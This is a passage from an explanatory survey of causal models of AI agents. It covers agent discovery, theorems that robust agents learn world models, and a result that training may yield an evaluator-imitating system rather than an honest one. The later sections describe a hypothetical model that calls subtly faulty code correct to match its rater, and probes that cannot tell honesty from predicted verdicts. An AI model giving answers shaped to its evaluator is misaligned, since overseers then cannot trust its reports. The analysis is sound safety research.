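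Moving the cheese to the left also changes the mouse's policy, so the graph has an arrow from the cheese's location to the policy. This arrow passes the first test because the utility has no children, and the second because a mouse whose choice did not affect its position would have no reason to care where the cheese was. The arrow is therefore terminal, and the procedure correctly identifies the mouse's choice as a decision and finding cheese as its utility.

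Kenton and colleagues use mechanism nodes to correct the analysis of the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. The recommender may still agitate users if its click predictor learned from their past behaviour, but the original diagram does not show this. The diagram with mechanism nodes has an arrow from the mechanism for the user's influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another from the mechanism for predicted clicks to the recommender's policy.

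In the numerical example, if political posts agitated users only as often as apolitical ones do, the click rate for political posts would fall from 0.54 to 0.36, below the 0.46 for apolitical posts. The retrained system would then switch to apolitical posts, so its policy adapts to how posts affect users' moods. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

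Their procedure also helps with Christiano's example of a program in which one part estimates rewards and another picks the action with the highest estimate. It finds two agents, one trying to make accurate estimates and one trying to get a high estimate. A coarser diagram that treats the whole program as one agent is also accurate, and the tests for a single agent apply to it but not to the two-agent diagram.

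The procedure is guaranteed to recover the correct diagram only under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every intervention on a mechanism and break ties consistently. Experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way. Each agent must have its own utility and be able to affect it through its decisions. If a human and a robot share a utility, the procedure treats them as one agent. If two agents' decisions affect only each other's utility, it can wrongly label one agent's decision as a chance node.

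Whether a system can adapt also depends on where the modeller draws its boundary. An installed thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement usually stops adapting once training ends, so the agent is the training process rather than the trained policy. This distinction helps predict what training will produce, but it is less useful to someone who has only the finished system and cannot retrain it.

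### What an adaptable agent must have learned

An agent that adapts well to many changes must have some information about how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) formalizes this claim by defining an agent as something that returns a policy for each change in the environment, so all the changes are pre-policy. A policy's regret is how much less expected utility it gets than the best policy. The paper proves that if an agent's regret is low across a large enough set of changes, one can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's policies. The model's error shrinks as the regret does, and if the regret is zero, the model is exact.

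The two-node mouse shows how policies can reveal a probability. Suppose an experimenter does not know q, the probability that the cheese is on the right, but the mouse does. The experimenter announces that she will move the cheese to the left with probability m and otherwise leave it where it is. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − m)q, so the mouse should go right only if this is above 1/2. If the mouse switches to the left when m reaches 4/9, the experimenter can infer that

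q = 1 / (2 × (1 − 4/9)) = 0.9.

If the mouse's regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch slightly too early or too late, so the same observation shows only that q is between 0.81 and 0.99. With more variables, the experimenter can repeat the test while intervening on each one to find out which variables affect which others.

The theorem holds for almost all environments that have one decision and one known utility, and in which some changes require different policies. The decision must also not affect any other variable that affects the utility. The icy floor and recommender examples both violate this last condition, because the mouse's choice affects its position and the recommender changes users' opinions. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Ceriscioli and Mohan partly extended the result to such cases in 2025.

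*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The paper assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, and that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. If the agent has low regret on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a given state, its policy contains an accurate model of the effects of its actions.

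To see why goals can reveal such a model, suppose a mouse will step to the right 100 times on the icy floor, starting from the middle each time. It must first bet on whether it will land on the right more than k times. A mouse that bets well will switch from "yes" to "no" when k is about 75, and that switching point reveals how often it slips.

Neither theorem shows that a particular AI system has a world model. A chatbot that does well on familiar questions may have high regret after an unusual change, and nobody can test it on every change or goal. A chatbot also can't observe the whole state of the world, which includes its user's mood. When the theorems apply, they show that someone could work out a model from the agent's behaviour, but not where in the system the information is or whether anyone could read it there.

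The recovered models also do not determine counterfactuals about individuals. The model in the 2024 theorem consists of ordinary conditional probabilities. Even if an agent recommended the doctor's drug perfectly under every change in the environment, its policies would not determine p, the share of patients who would recover with or without the drug.

### Can training make a system report what it knows?

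If a capable system must have learned how its environment works, developers would like it to tell them what it has learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Developers can check answers about things they observe, but they also want answers about latent variables, which they cannot observe. A solution is a training strategy that produces a capable system and makes it answer questions about latent variables honestly.

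*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formulates the problem in causal influence diagrams. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, by an argument based on Richens and Everitt's theorem. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honest ones, but the developers can only reward answers that their evaluator believes are true.

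In one of the paper's examples, a system learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer rates its answers. During training, the engineer is always right. Later, the system sees code with a fault too subtle for her to find.

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest answer | Answer that imitates the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, in training | correct | correct | correct |
| faulty, in training | faulty | faulty | faulty |
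| subtly faulty, after training | correct | faulty | correct |

An honest system and an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the engineer would say, earn the same reward throughout training. The impossibility theorem rests on three premises:

- The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training data but makes some elsewhere.
- The training strategy is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training.

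It concludes that training may produce the simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof relies on a lemma about any two goals, one right and one wrong, that favour exactly the same policies in training but conflict elsewhere. If a system pursues the wrong goal with perfect competence in every situation, its policies in training are also optimal for the right goal. An indifferent training strategy may therefore produce this system, which then does badly at the right goal in some new situation. In the theorem, the right goal is to give the true answer and the wrong goal is to match the evaluator.

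A separate theorem covers cases where a system can learn to predict the mistakes an evaluator makes in training. If the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of fault, a system earns the most reward by calling code with that fault correct, so every optimal system is dishonest. Occasional random mistakes need not have this effect, because the system cannot predict them and the true answer may still be its best guess at the engineer's verdict. The theorem requires the same conditions as Richens and Everitt's, including that the decision affects nothing else that matters for the utility.

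The impossibility theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not establish how likely an honest system is. It also depends heavily on the premise of indifference. Real training methods may favour some solutions over others that score equally well, for instance because they are simpler. But the paper defines indifference by what the developers know, so they would need a reason to believe that their method favours honesty to escape the theorem, and good performance in training cannot provide one.

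The theorem does not rule out strategies that use more than the system's behaviour, and the paper suggests using interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings, to provide feedback. These methods face a similar difficulty. Suppose developers train a probe to read the system's beliefs from its internal activity and check it only on code the engineer can judge. A probe that reads the system's prediction of her verdict would pass just as well as one that reads its belief about the code. To tell the two probes apart, the developers need cases where they know she would be wrong, such as code with a deliberately hidden fault.
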